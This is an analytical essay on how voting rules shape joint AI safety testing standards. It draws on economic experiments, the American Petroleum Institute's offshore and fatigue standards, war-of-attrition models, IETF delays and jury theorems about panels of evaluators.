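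Tiered standards avoid the need to pay. The body could require 4 weeks of testing from everyone and offer an upper tier of 8 weeks to any developer that signs up. If D and E sign up, the five models get 28 weeks of testing, compared with 20 under a uniform standard of 4. This works if D and E want long tests because they worry about their own models, but not if they want 8 weeks only on condition that their rivals wait as long. A may also veto an upper tier that doesn't bind it, for fear that customers or courts will come to treat 8 weeks as normal care.

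A package can also win over a reluctant member. Suppose shared testing equipment is worth 3 units to A and would cost each of the others half a unit. With the default at 0 weeks, a package of 6 weeks plus the equipment leaves all five better off than no agreement. B would prefer 4 weeks and no equipment, so the group has to vote on the package before it settles on 4. Resnick's objection that vote trading leaves the reported faults in place applies if A is giving up a technical warning, but has less force if A is only giving up some time. Linking issues can also spread a deadlock, since A could withhold its vote on an incident-report template it likes until the others shorten the tests.

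### When the lowest proposal binds everyone

Economists have tested a lowest-common-denominator rule, in which each player proposes a minimum contribution to a shared fund and the lowest proposal becomes the minimum for all. *Fundraising through Competition* (Orzen, 2008) compared this rule with purely voluntary giving and with three schemes that offered a prize. Students played 25 rounds in groups of four, with new groups in each round. Each player had 100 tokens. A token was worth 2 points to a player who kept it, or 1 point to each of the four players if it went into the fund.

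A selfish player gives nothing voluntarily, because the player gives up 2 points for each token and gets back 1. Under the lowest-proposal rule, if the player with the lowest proposal raises it by one token, everybody gives one more, as long as the others have proposed more. That player then gives up 2 points and gets back 4. Players also don't risk giving a lot while others give little, because each player gives only as much as the lowest proposal.

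The lowest-proposal rule made almost no difference in the first round, when players gave an average of 45.9 tokens under it and 45.2 under voluntary giving. Over all rounds, the averages were 68.5 and 16.9. In the last round, every player under the rule gave all 100 tokens, while the average under voluntary giving had fallen to 3.2.

Dannenberg and colleagues used groups of ten and let players choose whether to join a coalition. A player acting alone did best by contributing 5 units, while the group did best if everyone contributed 50. Theory predicts that a coalition whose members fully count the benefits to each other will attract only three players, because a player who could become the fourth member earns 775 points by staying out and 700 by joining. Theory also predicts that halving the demands will raise membership to six.

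In an experiment reported by Dannenberg and colleagues, lower demands did not attract more members to a coalition. Membership and contributions both rose when members could propose minimum contributions and the lowest proposal bound the coalition. Founders choosing between a small, strict club and a broad, weak one may therefore gain no members by weakening the charter in advance. Some players still stayed out, and the members then became less willing to contribute. When the experimenters made all ten players take part, groups often came close to the best possible result.

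In both experiments all the players had identical payoffs, so the same high common level was in everyone's interest. Orzen discusses unequal players only in theory, for a version of the scheme with a prize. In that version, unequal players still contribute fully as long as each of them gains when all give more. Suppose that one of the four players got only 0.4 points from each token in the fund. If everyone contributed one more token, that player would give up 2 points and get back 1.6. The player would therefore propose zero, and the minimum for the whole group would be zero.

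The five developers are unequal in this way. Under a lowest-proposal rule, A's proposal of 2 weeks becomes the standard, though the others may test for longer. This is harsher on the others than ordinary unanimity, under which they can make A choose between a 4-week standard and none. The experiments suggest that a rule favouring the least willing member does little damage when members want similar things. They don't show how real people would behave when one member wants much less than the rest.

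### Offshore oil and the American Petroleum Institute

Real standards bodies rarely use either rule in its pure form, but people in the oil industry have made the same complaint about one of theirs, the American Petroleum Institute (API). The API is the main lobby of the US oil and gas industry and also develops many of the industry's technical standards. In April 2010 a well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out beneath the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon, killing 11 men and causing a vast oil spill. A national commission investigated the disaster and published its report in 2011.

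*Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of the Oil Spill Commission's report, relays an industry representative's view that API's proposed safety standards had increasingly failed to reflect the industry's best practice and instead expressed the "lowest common denominator", a level that almost all operators could readily achieve. The Department of the Interior had long adopted API's standards as formal regulations, so the commission concluded that their shortcomings had undermined the whole federal regulatory system. At the time of the blowout, federal rules had no meaningful requirements for cementing a well or testing the cement, and none for the pressure test that checks whether a well is sealed.

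Under this arrangement, if the industry could not agree on a demanding practice, the government often had no rule of its own to apply. Firms voting on a draft also had a reason to keep it mild, because they knew that a voluntary text might later become legally binding on them.

API tried to keep the default weak by opposing, for years, a requirement that companies show they had a complete safety management system, although it had published a voluntary practice on the subject, Recommended Practice 75, in 1993. The department made such systems mandatory only after the blowout, in rules that incorporated Recommended Practice 75. Many of the companies already worked under similar rules in the North Sea. From 2004 to 2009, the death rate per hour worked offshore was more than four times as high in US waters as in European waters. The commission attributes the gap to differences in safety culture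 and regulation, but comparing only two regions cannot show how much each contributed.

This history does not show that a veto lowered the standards. The commission relies on what industry officials told it, and it puts most of the blame on API's conflicting roles as standard-setter and lobbyist. It does call API culturally ill-suited, "as a consensus-based organization", to lead a safety revolution. API replied that the commission had cast doubt on an entire industry after studying one accident (National Geographic, 2011). API also said it had already begun developing a deepwater safety programme based on practices in the nuclear and chemical industries.

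API's written rules give no company a veto. Under API's *Procedures for Standards Development* (2025), a draft passes if a majority of eligible members vote and at least two-thirds of the votes cast, excluding abstentions, are in favour. Each company has one vote. The committee must consider a reasoned objection, but if it finds the objection unpersuasive, it may go ahead after telling the objector why and letting the other voters reconsider. A vote against without a stated reason does not count. The edition that applied in 2010 may have differed in detail, but the 2025 thresholds match the example that ANSI's *Consensus Vote* offers to standards developers.

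A two-thirds rule can still keep a standard low. In a committee of 15, six votes block a draft, so with no existing standard the sixth least willing member has roughly the power that A has under unanimity. Companies can also stop a standard before anyone drafts it. API's procedures normally require a policy committee to approve each new project, and only API member companies can vote on those committees. Outsiders who can vote on a draft therefore can't put a subject on the agenda without the industry's agreement.

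### The dispute over worker fatigue

The history of another API standard points to a different cause of weakness, a majority drawn mostly from one side. In March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers and injured 180. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, found that the operators were probably fatigued. They had been working 12-hour shifts, some of them for 29 days in a row. In 2007 the CSB asked API and the United Steelworkers union to jointly develop a consensus standard limiting hours and days of work.

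API set up a committee, and the union joined it. According to CSB's *Draft Recommendations Evaluation for Public Comment* (2013), the early committee typically had one to three union representatives, 15 to 20 from the refining, chemical and construction industries, and fewer than five other voting members. Industry's smallest possible share on these figures was 15 of 22 votes, or 68%. Under API's current two-thirds rule, industry could have passed a draft without any other votes.

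The union withdrew in August 2009 to protest this imbalance. API, quoted in Occupational Health & Safety's *Steelworkers, API Part Ways on Refinery Fatigue Standard* (2009), said it regretted that the union had left a process in its final stages and maintained that the work was following procedures approved by ANSI. The remaining members continued, and API published the standard, Recommended Practice 755, in April 2010. Under a unanimity rule, the union could have blocked it, leaving refineries with no common limit on hours.

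The CSB's staff accepted that API had advertised the committee openly and that the document contributed to safety. But they argued that a committee so dominated by one side had not produced an effective consensus, or a standard that the different groups could "own". They also objected that most of the important provisions used "should" instead of "shall", which made them optional. The optional provisions included having a written fatigue policy, naming a manager responsible for it and assessing whether a site had enough staff.

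The limits on working time were worded as requirements, but they were loose. The Texas City unit had been restarting after a maintenance shutdown, and for such shutdowns the document allowed 14 consecutive 12-hour shifts. API acknowledged in its own technical report that no peer-reviewed research had studied the risk of this schedule for workers who commute daily. The document also allowed 19 consecutive 8-hour shifts, which the same report described as far beyond standard scientific recommendations.

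Optional provisions let a committee describe good practice without forcing any member to follow it, which makes agreement easier. In the fatigue standard, however, the binding part depended on the optional part. Its drafters justified loose limits on hours by assuming that each company would run a full fatigue management programme, but the standard did not require most elements of such a programme.

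The staff proposed that the CSB classify the response to its recommendation as unacceptable. *CSB Sharply Criticizes API 755 and Seeks Public Comment*, a commentary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, reports that employers had objected to the review itself because the standard was new and companies were still putting it into practice. A second API standard from the same period, on process safety indicators, had a similar history. CSB (2013) records the same walkout over voting balance and the Board's finding that the document was valuable but fell short in important ways.

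API later revised the fatigue standard, and this time the union took part. Insurance Journal (2019) reported that the new edition was meant to tighten the limits on consecutive hours and days, including during shutdowns. According to CSB's *Recommendations Status Change Summary* (2021), several provisions had changed from "should" to "shall", the most dangerous exceptions needed stricter approval, and the limits on hours were simpler and more flexible. The Board accepted the result in January 2021, almost 14 years after its request. In October 2022 it closed API's part of the recommendation on safety indicators as an acceptable alternative to what it had asked for, according to CSB's *Status Change Summary* (2022).

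The revision shows that a consensus body can strengthen a standard that its critics consider weak, though it is harder to say why this one did. The union had returned, the committee was more diverse, and a federal agency had kept its recommendation open for years, which kept API from presenting the first edition as final.

API's current rules would make a repeat of the early committee difficult. On safety standards, no interest category may hold more than a third of the votes, so refinery operators could not reach two-thirds alone. But the protection depends on how the body defines its categories. If operators form one third of a committee and their suppliers and contractors form another third, the two can pass a draft even if everyone else opposes it.

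### Whether members comply with standards they accepted

Defenders of consensus argue that a modest standard that everyone accepts may achieve more than a strict one that outvoted members ignore. Suppose the default is 0 weeks and the five developers choose between a unanimous standard of 4 weeks and a majority standard of 6. If all five comply with the unanimous standard, the models get 20 weeks of testing in total. If A ignores the majority standard and does no shared testing, the other four still do 24 weeks. If B ignores it too, the total falls to 18. On this crude measure, the majority standard is better unless both developers that wanted less than 6 weeks ignore it completely.

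The experiments support part of the defence, since players were more willing to join and contribute when they had a say in the rules. But a member that argues its case and then loses a majority vote has also had a say, so these results don't establish that unanimity would secure more compliance than majority rule.

Industry compliance records are also hard to interpret because firms will comply almost perfectly with a standard that requires only what they already do. If the commission's informant was right that nearly every operator could readily meet API's standards, high compliance would be little evidence that consensus had changed anyone's behaviour. A fair test would compare what firms did before and after adopting a standard, and would count the firms that refused to adopt it.

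## Delay and deadlock under consensus

The five-developer example let members keep making proposals until none could pass, and assumed that delay did them no harm. Real talks take months or years, and a body that needs everyone's agreement can go on talking even when every member would gain from a deal. Each member may be waiting for another to give way, which can be a sensible choice for each of them but leave them all worse off.

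Economists call such a contest a war of attrition. Every day it lasts hurts both rivals, and whoever gives up first loses. *Coordination through Committees and Markets* (Farrell and Saloner, 1988) was the first paper to model a standards committee this way.

### Two firms that wait for each other

Suppose two developers each have a protocol for testing models, and their joint body can adopt only one. Adoption is worth *W* to the firm whose protocol wins and *L* to the other, which has to retrain its staff and rebuild its tools. Each firm prefers its own protocol to its rival's, and its rival's to none, so *W* > *L* > 0. Until one firm concedes, neither gets anything. Both discount the future at a rate *r*. If *r* is 0.1, a payoff loses roughly 10% of its value for every year of delay.

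Neither firm can plan to concede on a date that its rival can predict, because the rival would simply hold out until then. In the symmetric equilibrium, each firm therefore concedes at random. Let *h* be the rate per year at which the rival concedes. A firm that waits a short time d*t* has a chance *h* d*t* of gaining *W* − *L*, but it loses *rL* d*t* by postponing the *L* it could have had at once. It is willing to do either only if the two amounts are equal:

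*h*(*W* − *L*) = *rL*, so *h* = *rL*/(*W* − *L*)

Either firm may end the deadlock, so it ends at the rate 2*h*, and the expected delay is 1/(2*h*) = (*W* − *L*)/(2*rL*).

If winning is worth *W* = 10, losing is worth *L* = 6 and *r* = 0.1, the expected delay is 3.3 years, and there is a 22% chance that the body will still have no protocol after five years. Lowering *W* to 7 cuts the expected delay to 10 months. Keeping *W* at 10 but lowering *L* to 0.5 raises the expected delay to 95 years, effectively a permanent deadlock.

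Waiting uses up everything the firms could gain by winning. Each firm is indifferent between waiting and conceding at once, so the contest is worth only 6 to it on average, whereas a coin toss on the first day would be worth 8. If the firms are more impatient and *r* doubles to 0.2, the expected delay halves, but each year of delay reduces the firms' payoffs twice as much, so the contest is still worth 6.

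Farrell and Saloner nevertheless found that a committee does better than a market in which firms commit separately and hope that others follow. The committee is slower but more likely to reach a common standard, and that benefit outweighs the delay. It does better still if firms can also go ahead on their own while the talks continue. But their model is about compatibility, where one firm's commitment gives its rivals a reason to follow. A costly safety test gives rivals much less reason to follow, so a firm that moves first may end up testing alone.

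### When waiting picks the better protocol

A coin toss looks attractive in this example because the two protocols are equally good. *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization* (Farrell and Simcoe 2009), a working paper published as a journal article in 2012, models proposals that differ in quality. Each firm knows only the quality of its own proposal, and both firms benefit more when the body adopts a better one. A firm with a better protocol gains more by winning, so it holds out longer. In the symmetric equilibrium, the better protocol always wins, but only after a delay.

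The delay depends on what Farrell and Simcoe call vested interest, *v* = (*W* − *L*)/*L*, which is 0.67 when *W* is 10 and *L* is 6. As *v* approaches zero, so does the delay. They then add a neutral chair who cannot judge quality but can end the contest with a coin toss. Firms with better protocols hold out longer before conceding. Let *q* be the quality at which a firm would concede now, and G(*q*) the average quality of all protocols at least that good. The chair should keep waiting while G(*q*) exceeds (1 + *v*)*q*.

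The table applies their formulas to a case in which quality is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, with *L* = 6 and *r* = 0.1. It gives the expected quality of the adopted protocol, discounted for delay. A chair who could see the quality of both protocols would achieve 0.67.

| *W* | Coin toss on the first day | Wait until a firm concedes | Wait, then toss a coin | Best time for the toss |
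|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 17 months |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 16 months |
| 18 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.55 | 10 months |

When the firms have little at stake, waiting separates good protocols from bad ones with little loss, and the chair adds almost nothing. When winning is worth three times as much as losing, waiting is worse than tossing a coin immediately, and having the chair step in after 10 months is better than either.

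Farrell and Simcoe doubt that a standards body could openly choose between proposals by coin toss, since firms might not adopt the result and might submit weak proposals hoping to get lucky. They suggest giving a neutral participant the tie-breaking vote. The body would have to agree on this before the firms know how good their proposals are, because a firm with a strong proposal prefers to keep waiting.

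The case for waiting also assumes that firms hold out only because their proposals are good. Farrell and Simcoe acknowledge that large firms' proposals may win because large firms often need a standard less than small ones do. In a joint safety body, a developer with no release planned could outlast one that urgently needs an agreed test. The case for waiting also counts only the firms' payoffs. If people outside the industry suffer most of the accidents that a common test would prevent, the firms will wait longer than is good for the public, even when waiting suits the firms.

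### Shortening the wait

Narrowing the gap between *W* and *L* shortens the contest. If the two firms agree in advance that the winner will give the loser tools and training worth 1.5 units, winning is worth 8.5 and losing 7.5, and the expected delay falls from 3.3 years to 8 months. According to Farrell and Simcoe, standards bodies discourage outright payments, partly because they fear antitrust law and partly because firms might submit weak proposals just to be bought off. Rules that make patent owners license on reasonable terms also narrow the gap, because they limit what the winner can charge the loser.

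A body can also start before its members have invested in their own methods, although it will then know less about which method is best. Alternatively, it can adopt both proposals, as a committee on computer modems did in the 1980s when it ended an impasse by writing two protocols into one standard, V.42. A committee on ultra-wideband wireless disbanded after three years because its rival factions could not compromise. If a body adopts two protocols for shared testing, however, their results may not be comparable.

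Meeting more often is unlikely to help much if members spend the time holding out rather than drafting. A deadline that ends the talks without a standard is also unlikely to help much, because members can start again the next day. A deadline works better if a regulator will choose a standard on that date.

### Commercial stakes in internet standards

The best evidence on delay in a real consensus body comes from the IETF, the internet standards organisation that works by rough consensus. The private sector's share of participants rose from about half in the early 1990s to more than 80% by 2001. *Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe 2010, manuscript; published as an article in 2012) examined whether this change had slowed the organisation down, using 3,521 drafts submitted to its working groups between 1993 and 2003.

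Simcoe measured commercial interest by the "suit-to-beard" ratio, the share of email domains on a working group's mailing list that ended in .com or .net, with some adjustments for other countries. Because commercially important standards may also be technically harder, he used a control group of documents that the IETF publishes without endorsing. These go through the same process, often in the same working groups, but firms have little reason to fight over them. Standards took 774 days on average, and the control documents took 595.

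Each additional percentage point of private-sector participation added 7.8 days to the time a standard took, compared with the control group. Participation rose by 30 points in the 1990s, which implies about eight extra months for a typical standard. Simcoe's other main estimates range from 4.2 to 12.3 days per point, or roughly four months to a year for the 30-point rise. The effect was largest for protocols close to the applications that firms were selling.

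Standards with academic or non-profit authors took about five months longer still, relative to the control group. Simcoe suggests that these authors had less to offer in a compromise, since they could not trade patent licences or support in other committees. This result is weaker, because the difference shrinks to three months and is no longer statistically significant when he compares documents from the same working group.

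In Simcoe's model, committee members can make concessions, and some delay is useful because proposals improve while the committee searches. The search goes on too long only if members favour different technologies and concessions are inefficient, meaning the giver loses more than the receiver gains. Both conditions probably hold when competing developers choose a common test.

The study compares committees with more and less at stake under the same decision rule, so it cannot show how much faster a majority vote would have been. IETF chairs could already override an objection that the group had properly considered. Chairs cannot do this in a body that uses strict consensus, and if all its members are companies, its share of corporate participants is at the top of Simcoe's range.

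### Voting rules and delay in the laboratory

Experiments can change the decision rule while keeping everything else the same. Miller and Vanberg (2013), in *Decision costs in legislative bargaining*, had 48 Oxford students divide £20 in groups of three. The computer picked one player's proposal at random, and if the group rejected it, the sum shrank by 10% and a new round began. For half the students, a proposal needed two of three votes to pass, and for the other half it needed all three. Each student played 15 times, in a new group each time.

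Under majority rule, 87% of first-round proposals passed, compared with 70% under unanimity. Some of this gap would exist even if the rule didn't change how anyone voted, because three people are less likely to agree than two. But individual players were also harder to please under unanimity. When offered about 30% of the money, which standard theory predicts they should accept, they rejected the offer 64% of the time under unanimity and 48% under majority rule. Above that level, players accepted about 90% of offers under either rule.

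Miller and Vanberg think the difference comes from fear of exclusion. Under majority rule, a player who rejects an offer may get nothing in the next round, because the proposer needs only one other vote. In the last ten games, 78% of majority-rule proposals gave one player nothing. Under unanimity, the proposer could not leave anyone out, so refusing was safer, and almost every proposal gave each player at least 30%.

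The delay was fairly cheap. If proposals in later rounds had passed at the same rates as in the first, a group would have lost about 4% of its money to delay under unanimity and 1.5% under majority rule. A cautious player might gladly give up the difference to avoid being shut out. *Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining* (Miller and Vanberg, 2014) reports a later experiment in which proposals failed more often in larger groups under both rules. Unanimity caused more delay than majority rule in both small and large groups, but its effect was no greater in large groups, contrary to one of the paper's hypotheses.

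Hoffer and Niederjohn (2025), in *An experimental investigation of the calculus of consent*, let groups choose their own decision rule. Groups tended to choose rules that needed fewer members to agree when decisions were costly to reach and members stood to lose little if outvoted, and they earned more under such rules.

In the 2013 experiment, players could bargain only by voting no. Members of a real body talk first, which could reduce delay or add to it. They might discover what others will accept before anyone calls a vote, or they might announce demands that they then find hard to abandon. Miller and Vanberg expected the opportunity to state demands to add to delay under unanimity. Talking also takes time. *Legislative bargaining with costly communication* (Merkel and Vanberg, 2020) reports an experiment in which players could talk before each proposal, but every second of talk raised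 the chance that the game would end before anyone could propose anything. A group in that position can lose everything without a single failed vote, so rejection rates alone would miss much of what groups lose in trying to agree.

### Negotiated rulemaking

In negotiated rulemaking, a committee of affected parties seeks consensus on a draft regulation. Supporters promised that this would save time and prevent lawsuits. According to a government review, it had saved the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) up to 18 months compared with the ordinary process. In *Assessing Consensus*, Coglianese (1997) tested both promises using the record of all federal agencies since 1983.

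By the end of 1996, agencies had announced 67 such negotiations. Of these, 35 had led to completed rules, 19 were still pending, and agencies had abandoned 13 before any consensus developed. Not all 13 were deadlocks, since Coglianese also counted cases in which the agency never started the talks or withdrew the planned regulation. Negotiated rules made up less than 0.1% of all final rules in the period.

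Coglianese found that negotiated rules took as long as ordinary ones or longer, according to Government Executive's *Study* (1998), a news report on his results. Opponents challenged 6 of the EPA's 12 negotiated rules in court, compared with about a quarter of all EPA rules. Twelve is a small number, but if negotiated rules faced the same one-in-four risk, six or more challenges would occur only about 5% of the time. The comparison is imperfect because agencies chose which rules to negotiate and may have picked unusually contentious ones. Coglianese argued that negotiation adds new things to fight about and raises participants' expectations too high.

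Philip Harter, a lawyer whom many regard as the main architect of the Negotiated Rulemaking Act, disputed Coglianese's findings. According to *Assessing the Advocacy of Negotiated Rulemaking* (Coglianese, 2001), Harter objected to how Coglianese had measured the length of the process and said he had overlooked differences between lawsuits. Harter also argued that the findings didn't matter much because negotiation had produced better rules. Coglianese replied that these criticisms ignored basic standards of empirical research and that Harter had no credible evidence of better rules. Harter's point about lawsuits is reasonable in principle, since a dispute over one clause is less serious than an attack on a whole regulation, and a simple count treats them alike. But it would not show that negotiation produces rules faster.

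Freeman and Langbein defend negotiation on other grounds. Drawing on research into EPA rulemakings, they conclude that it is better at generating information, helping participants learn and building trust, and that it makes rules more acceptable to participants. Preliminary results from the same research, which Coglianese cites, show a smaller advantage on one measure. In negotiated rulemaking, 85% of participants said the benefits of taking part at least equalled the costs, compared with 76% in the ordinary process, but the difference was not statistically significant.

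The EPA record suggests that joint safety bodies shouldn't choose consensus to save time. Negotiation wasn't faster even though the agency could fall back on its own rule, an option most private bodies lack. But these studies compared negotiation with a decision by a government agency, not with a majority vote among competitors.

### Three causes of inaction

When a body fails to act, its members may really disagree, may be holding out for concessions, or may be relying on another member's objection to avoid stating their own. These causes need different remedies, but the minutes can look the same in all three cases.

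When members really disagree, no available proposal suits everyone, as when the five developers faced a legal default of 5 weeks. Some of them would rather keep the 5 weeks than accept a rival's proposal, so this is not a war of attrition, which requires each side to prefer its rival's proposal to the default. The body can let objectors opt out, offer a voluntary upper tier or lower its voting threshold. It can also decide that the default is acceptable, because a veto that protects a member from a real loss is working as intended.

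A member holds out when it would accept a proposal but refuses it to get something more. The high-cost firm from the opening example would be holding out if it demanded far more than its 1 unit of compensation. One sign is an objection that shrinks as the offer grows or disappears as a credible deadline approaches. Letting the firm opt out is a poor remedy because it rewards the firm with free benefits from the others' testing. Requiring only four of five votes is better because no single firm can then block the proposal. The members can also agree on a compensation formula before they know who will claim it, although a firm may still exaggerate its costs.

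Opposition is hardest to detect when one member hides behind another's veto. Suppose everyone knows that firm A will veto a longer testing period. Firm C also opposes it but does not want customers or legislators to find out. C can safely vote yes because A's veto will stop the measure anyway, so the record shows four firms in favour and one against. If the other members spend a year winning A's consent through concessions, C will then have to object openly, and the concessions will not have secured the measure.

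Recorded votes don't expose C as long as A's opposition is certain. An anonymous poll before the formal vote would help more, because C could admit its opposition without being named and the others would learn that they have two firms to persuade. Under a four-vote rule, A's vote alone no longer blocks the measure, so C must either vote against it openly or accept the longer tests.

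## Combining evidence into a joint verdict on a product

Members of a joint safety body disagree over how long testing should last because they want different things. They may all want the right answer about whether a finished product is safe, though, and disagree only because each has seen different evidence. In that case, the decision rule affects how often the body blocks a safe product or lets an unsafe one through.

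Suppose five evaluators test a product separately. Each reaches the right conclusion with probability 0.8, whether the product is safe or not, and their mistakes are independent. For now, each votes for the conclusion she reached.

| "Unsafe" votes needed to block | Share of unsafe products it blocks | Share of safe products it blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (all must agree to block) | 33% | 0.03% |
| 4 | 74% | 0.7% |
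| 3 (majority) | 94% | 6% |
| 2 | 99.3% | 26% |
| 1 (all must agree to clear) | 99.97% | 67% |

A charter that calls for "a unanimous verdict" could mean either of two nearly opposite rules. If all five evaluators must say "unsafe" to block a release, a product goes on sale when they disagree, and the body misses two-thirds of unsafe products. If all five must say "safe" to clear a release, a product stays off the market when they disagree, and the body catches practically every unsafe product but also holds back two-thirds of the safe ones.

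The best threshold for blocking a product depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Each evaluator's finding changes the odds by a factof four, because she is four times as likely to be right as wrong. If safe and unsafe products are equally common, two "unsafe" findings and three "safe" ones leave the odds at 4 to 1 that the product is safe. Blocking on two votes therefore makes sense only if releasing an unsafe product is at least four times as bad as blocking a safe one. Blocking on a single vote makes sense only if it is at least 64 times as bad. Majority rule is best when neither mistake is more than four times as bad as the other.

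Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785, shows that if voters judge independently and each is more often right than wrong, the probability that the majority is right approaches certainty as the number of voters grows. With 11 evaluators instead of five, a majority is right 98.8% of the time, whereas a panel that must agree unanimously to block a product blocks only 9% of unsafe ones. The theorem doesn't hold without that independence. If all five evaluators run the same benchmark and share its blind spots, their five verdicts provide no more information than one, and every rule in the table blocks 80% of unsafe products and 20% of safe ones.

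The example also treats clean and bad results as equally informative, but in practice finding a serious flaw is usually stronger evidence than failing to find one. Suppose each of the five evaluators has a 50% chance of finding a flaw in an unsafe product and a 1% chance of a false alarm on a safe one. A majority rule then catches only half of the unsafe products. If one report is enough to block, the panel catches 97% of them and blocks 5% of the safe ones. Requiring all five to agree before clearing a product makes sense here, because one flaw report multiplies the odds that the product is unsafe by 50, while four clean reports together divide them by only 15.

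### Voting against one's own evidence

Evaluators who want the right verdict may still have a reason to vote against their own findings. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) made this argument about juries in *Convicting the Innocent*, and it applies directly to a testing panel.

Suppose, as before, that each evaluator is right with probability 0.8, and that all five must vote "unsafe" to block a release. One of them has found nothing wrong. Her vote changes the outcome only if the other four all vote "unsafe". If they vote honestly, their votes imply odds of 256 to 1 that the product is unsafe, and her own clean result lowers these only to 64 to 1. She should therefore vote "unsafe" unless she thinks blocking a safe product is more than 64 times as bad as releasing an unsafe one.

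If every evaluator did this, the votes would carry no information and she would have no reason to trust them over her own tests. In equilibrium, evaluators with a bad result always vote "unsafe" and those with a clean result do so with some probability *σ*. An evaluator then votes "unsafe" with probability *u* = 0.8 + 0.2*σ* if the product is unsafe and *s* = 0.2 + 0.8*σ* if it is safe. When both mistakes are equally bad, an evaluator with a clean result is indifferent between her two votes if the four other votes exactly offset her own finding:

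(*u*/*s*)⁴ = 4, so *σ* ≈ 0.56

| Rule and behaviour | Share of unsafe products it blocks | Share of safe products it blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Five votes to block, honest voting | 33% | 0.03% |
| Five votes to block, strategic voting | 63% | 11% |
| Majority | 94% | 6% |

Honest voting is an equilibrium under majority rule here, because an evaluator's vote changes the outcome only when the other four split two against two, and her own finding then breaks the tie. Strategic voting helps the unanimous panel catch more unsafe products, but the panel still misses more of them than a majority would. It also blocks nearly twice as many safe products, even though the unanimity rule appears to protect them most.

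Feddersen and Pesendorfer proved that a unanimity rule can make both kinds of error likely, and that a larger jury may convict more innocent people. In this example, expanding the panel from five to 11 evaluators raises the share of safe products it blocks from 11% to 14%. As the panel grows further, that share approaches 16%, and the panel still misses about 37% of unsafe products. Under majority rule, both error rates approach zero as the panel grows.

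The theorem assumes that jurors have independent private evidence, want the same thing and cannot talk before voting, and that a jury that fails to agree acquits. It also assumes that no single piece of evidence is strong enough to outweigh everyone else's, and that jurors can work out what the others' votes imply. Real evaluators may not reason this way, especially if they feel a professional duty to report what they found.

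The same reasoning applies in reverse when all five must say "safe" to clear a product. An evaluator with a worrying result would be overruling four colleagues who found nothing, so she votes "safe" 56% of the time. The panel then releases 11% of unsafe products, instead of the 0.03% it would release if everyone voted according to their own results. An evaluator whose flaw report multiplies the odds that the product is unsafe by 50 has no such reason to vote "safe", because her finding outweighs the other four.

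### Discussion before the vote

*In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan, 2000) replied that, unlike jurors in the model, real jurors talk before they vote and must be unanimous to acquit as well as to convict, with a mistrial if they cannot agree.

For a testing panel, a mistrial would mean another round of tests. Suppose the panel repeats its tests with fresh evidence until all five evaluators agree. If four vote "unsafe" and the fifth joins them despite a clean result, the panel blocks a product that has a 1 in 65 chance of being safe. If she votes honestly, the panel retests, and its eventual verdict will be wrong only about once in a thousand cases. She therefore does better by voting honestly, provided that retests are free. The panel would need about three rounds on average.

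With discussion, however, the five can reveal their results in a straw poll, and each can then base her final vote on all five findings. If they agree about what should follow from any given set of findings, nobody gains by lying. The working-paper version of Coughlan's article (1997) concludes that when jurors vote honestly under these conditions, unanimity produces fewer errors than any other rule.

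Gerardi and Yariv (2007), in *Deliberative Voting*, show that once voters can talk before voting, all rules short of unanimity can produce the same outcomes. If the five evaluators all vote the way their discussion points, and blocking takes two, three or four votes, no single evaluator can change the result by switching, so none has a reason to. If unanimity is required either to block or to approve, one evaluator can change the result. Non-unanimous civil juries in American state courts require between two-thirds and seven-eighths of the votes, and on this argument those differences may matter little once jurors have talked. But the finding is about which outcomes are possible, and a group may settle on a bad one.

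Members may not tell the truth in the discussion. Feddersen told Chen (2002), in *Judging the Jury Vote*, that unanimity did not seem to promote discussion as well as some people had thought. Austen-Smith and Feddersen (2006) explain in *Deliberation, Preference Uncertainty, and Voting Rules* that under a unanimity rule, members can be relied on to reveal everything only if they all know that they would want the same decision on the same evidence.

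Suppose five evaluators report their results to each other and then vote, and all five must vote to block a product for it to be blocked. One evaluator is strict and would block it on three bad results out of five. She suspects that some of her colleagues are lenient and would want four. Her own tests found no problem, but she considers reporting a bad result. If three colleagues have bad results, her lie raises the total to four and persuades the lenient ones to block the product, as she wants. If only two have bad results, her lie might persuade the others to block a product that she would rather release, but the unanimity rule lets her prevent this by voting against blocking, so the lie cannot hurt her.

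Under majority rule, exaggerating can hurt her, because the others can block the product without her vote. If she regards both mistakes as equally bad, she should tell the truth unless she is at least 1.5 times as likely to have three or more lenient colleagues as three or more strict ones. She is honest because she is unsure how strict they are. If she knew that three were lenient, she would exaggerate under majority rule too. Austen-Smith and Feddersen argue that full sharing requires such uncertainty.

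In the example, evaluators can invent results. Mathis (2011) extended Austen-Smith and Feddersen's model by allowing members to present verifiable evidence. If the strict evaluator has to show her test logs, she cannot invent a failure. She can only withhold a clean result, and colleagues who know that she ran the tests will assume that a missing result was clean. They can infer this easily when all five must agree to block, because evaluators then gain only by exaggerating danger. Under majority rule, a missing result is harder to interpret, since a strict evaluator might be hiding a clean result and a lenient one a bad result. Verifiable evidence can therefore remove the disadvantage that unanimity has when members rely on each other's word.

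The decision rule also affects how much evidence a panel collects. In *Deliberating Collective Decisions*, Chan, Lizzeri and colleagues model a committee that can vote at any time or keep investigating. They find that rules closer to unanimity lead to longer deliberation and more accurate decisions, and that majority rule is more vulnerable to impatient members. On a panel of five, three impatient evaluators can end the testing under majority rule, whereas a unanimity rule lets one patient colleague keep it going. Some of the delay that unanimity causes may therefore improve verdicts, if members spend the time testing.

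### What people did in the experiments

Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000), in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, tested the theory on groups of three and six. They compared majority rule with unanimity, with and without discussion before the vote. Under unanimity, a large fraction of subjects voted for the equivalent of conviction even when their own evidence pointed to innocence, roughly as Feddersen and Pesendorfer had predicted. The theory predicted the groups' decisions less well.

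Under a unanimity rule, small departures from the voting that the theory predicts cause large changes in how often a group convicts. When each person's evidence is right 80% of the time, the theory predicts that people holding "innocent" evidence will vote to convict 29% of the time in groups of three and 63% in groups of six. A group of six would then convict 12% of innocent defendants. If members with "innocent" evidence voted to convict only 45% of the time, the group would convict 3%. An experiment can therefore show that people vote strategically without showing that unanimity harms innocent defendants.

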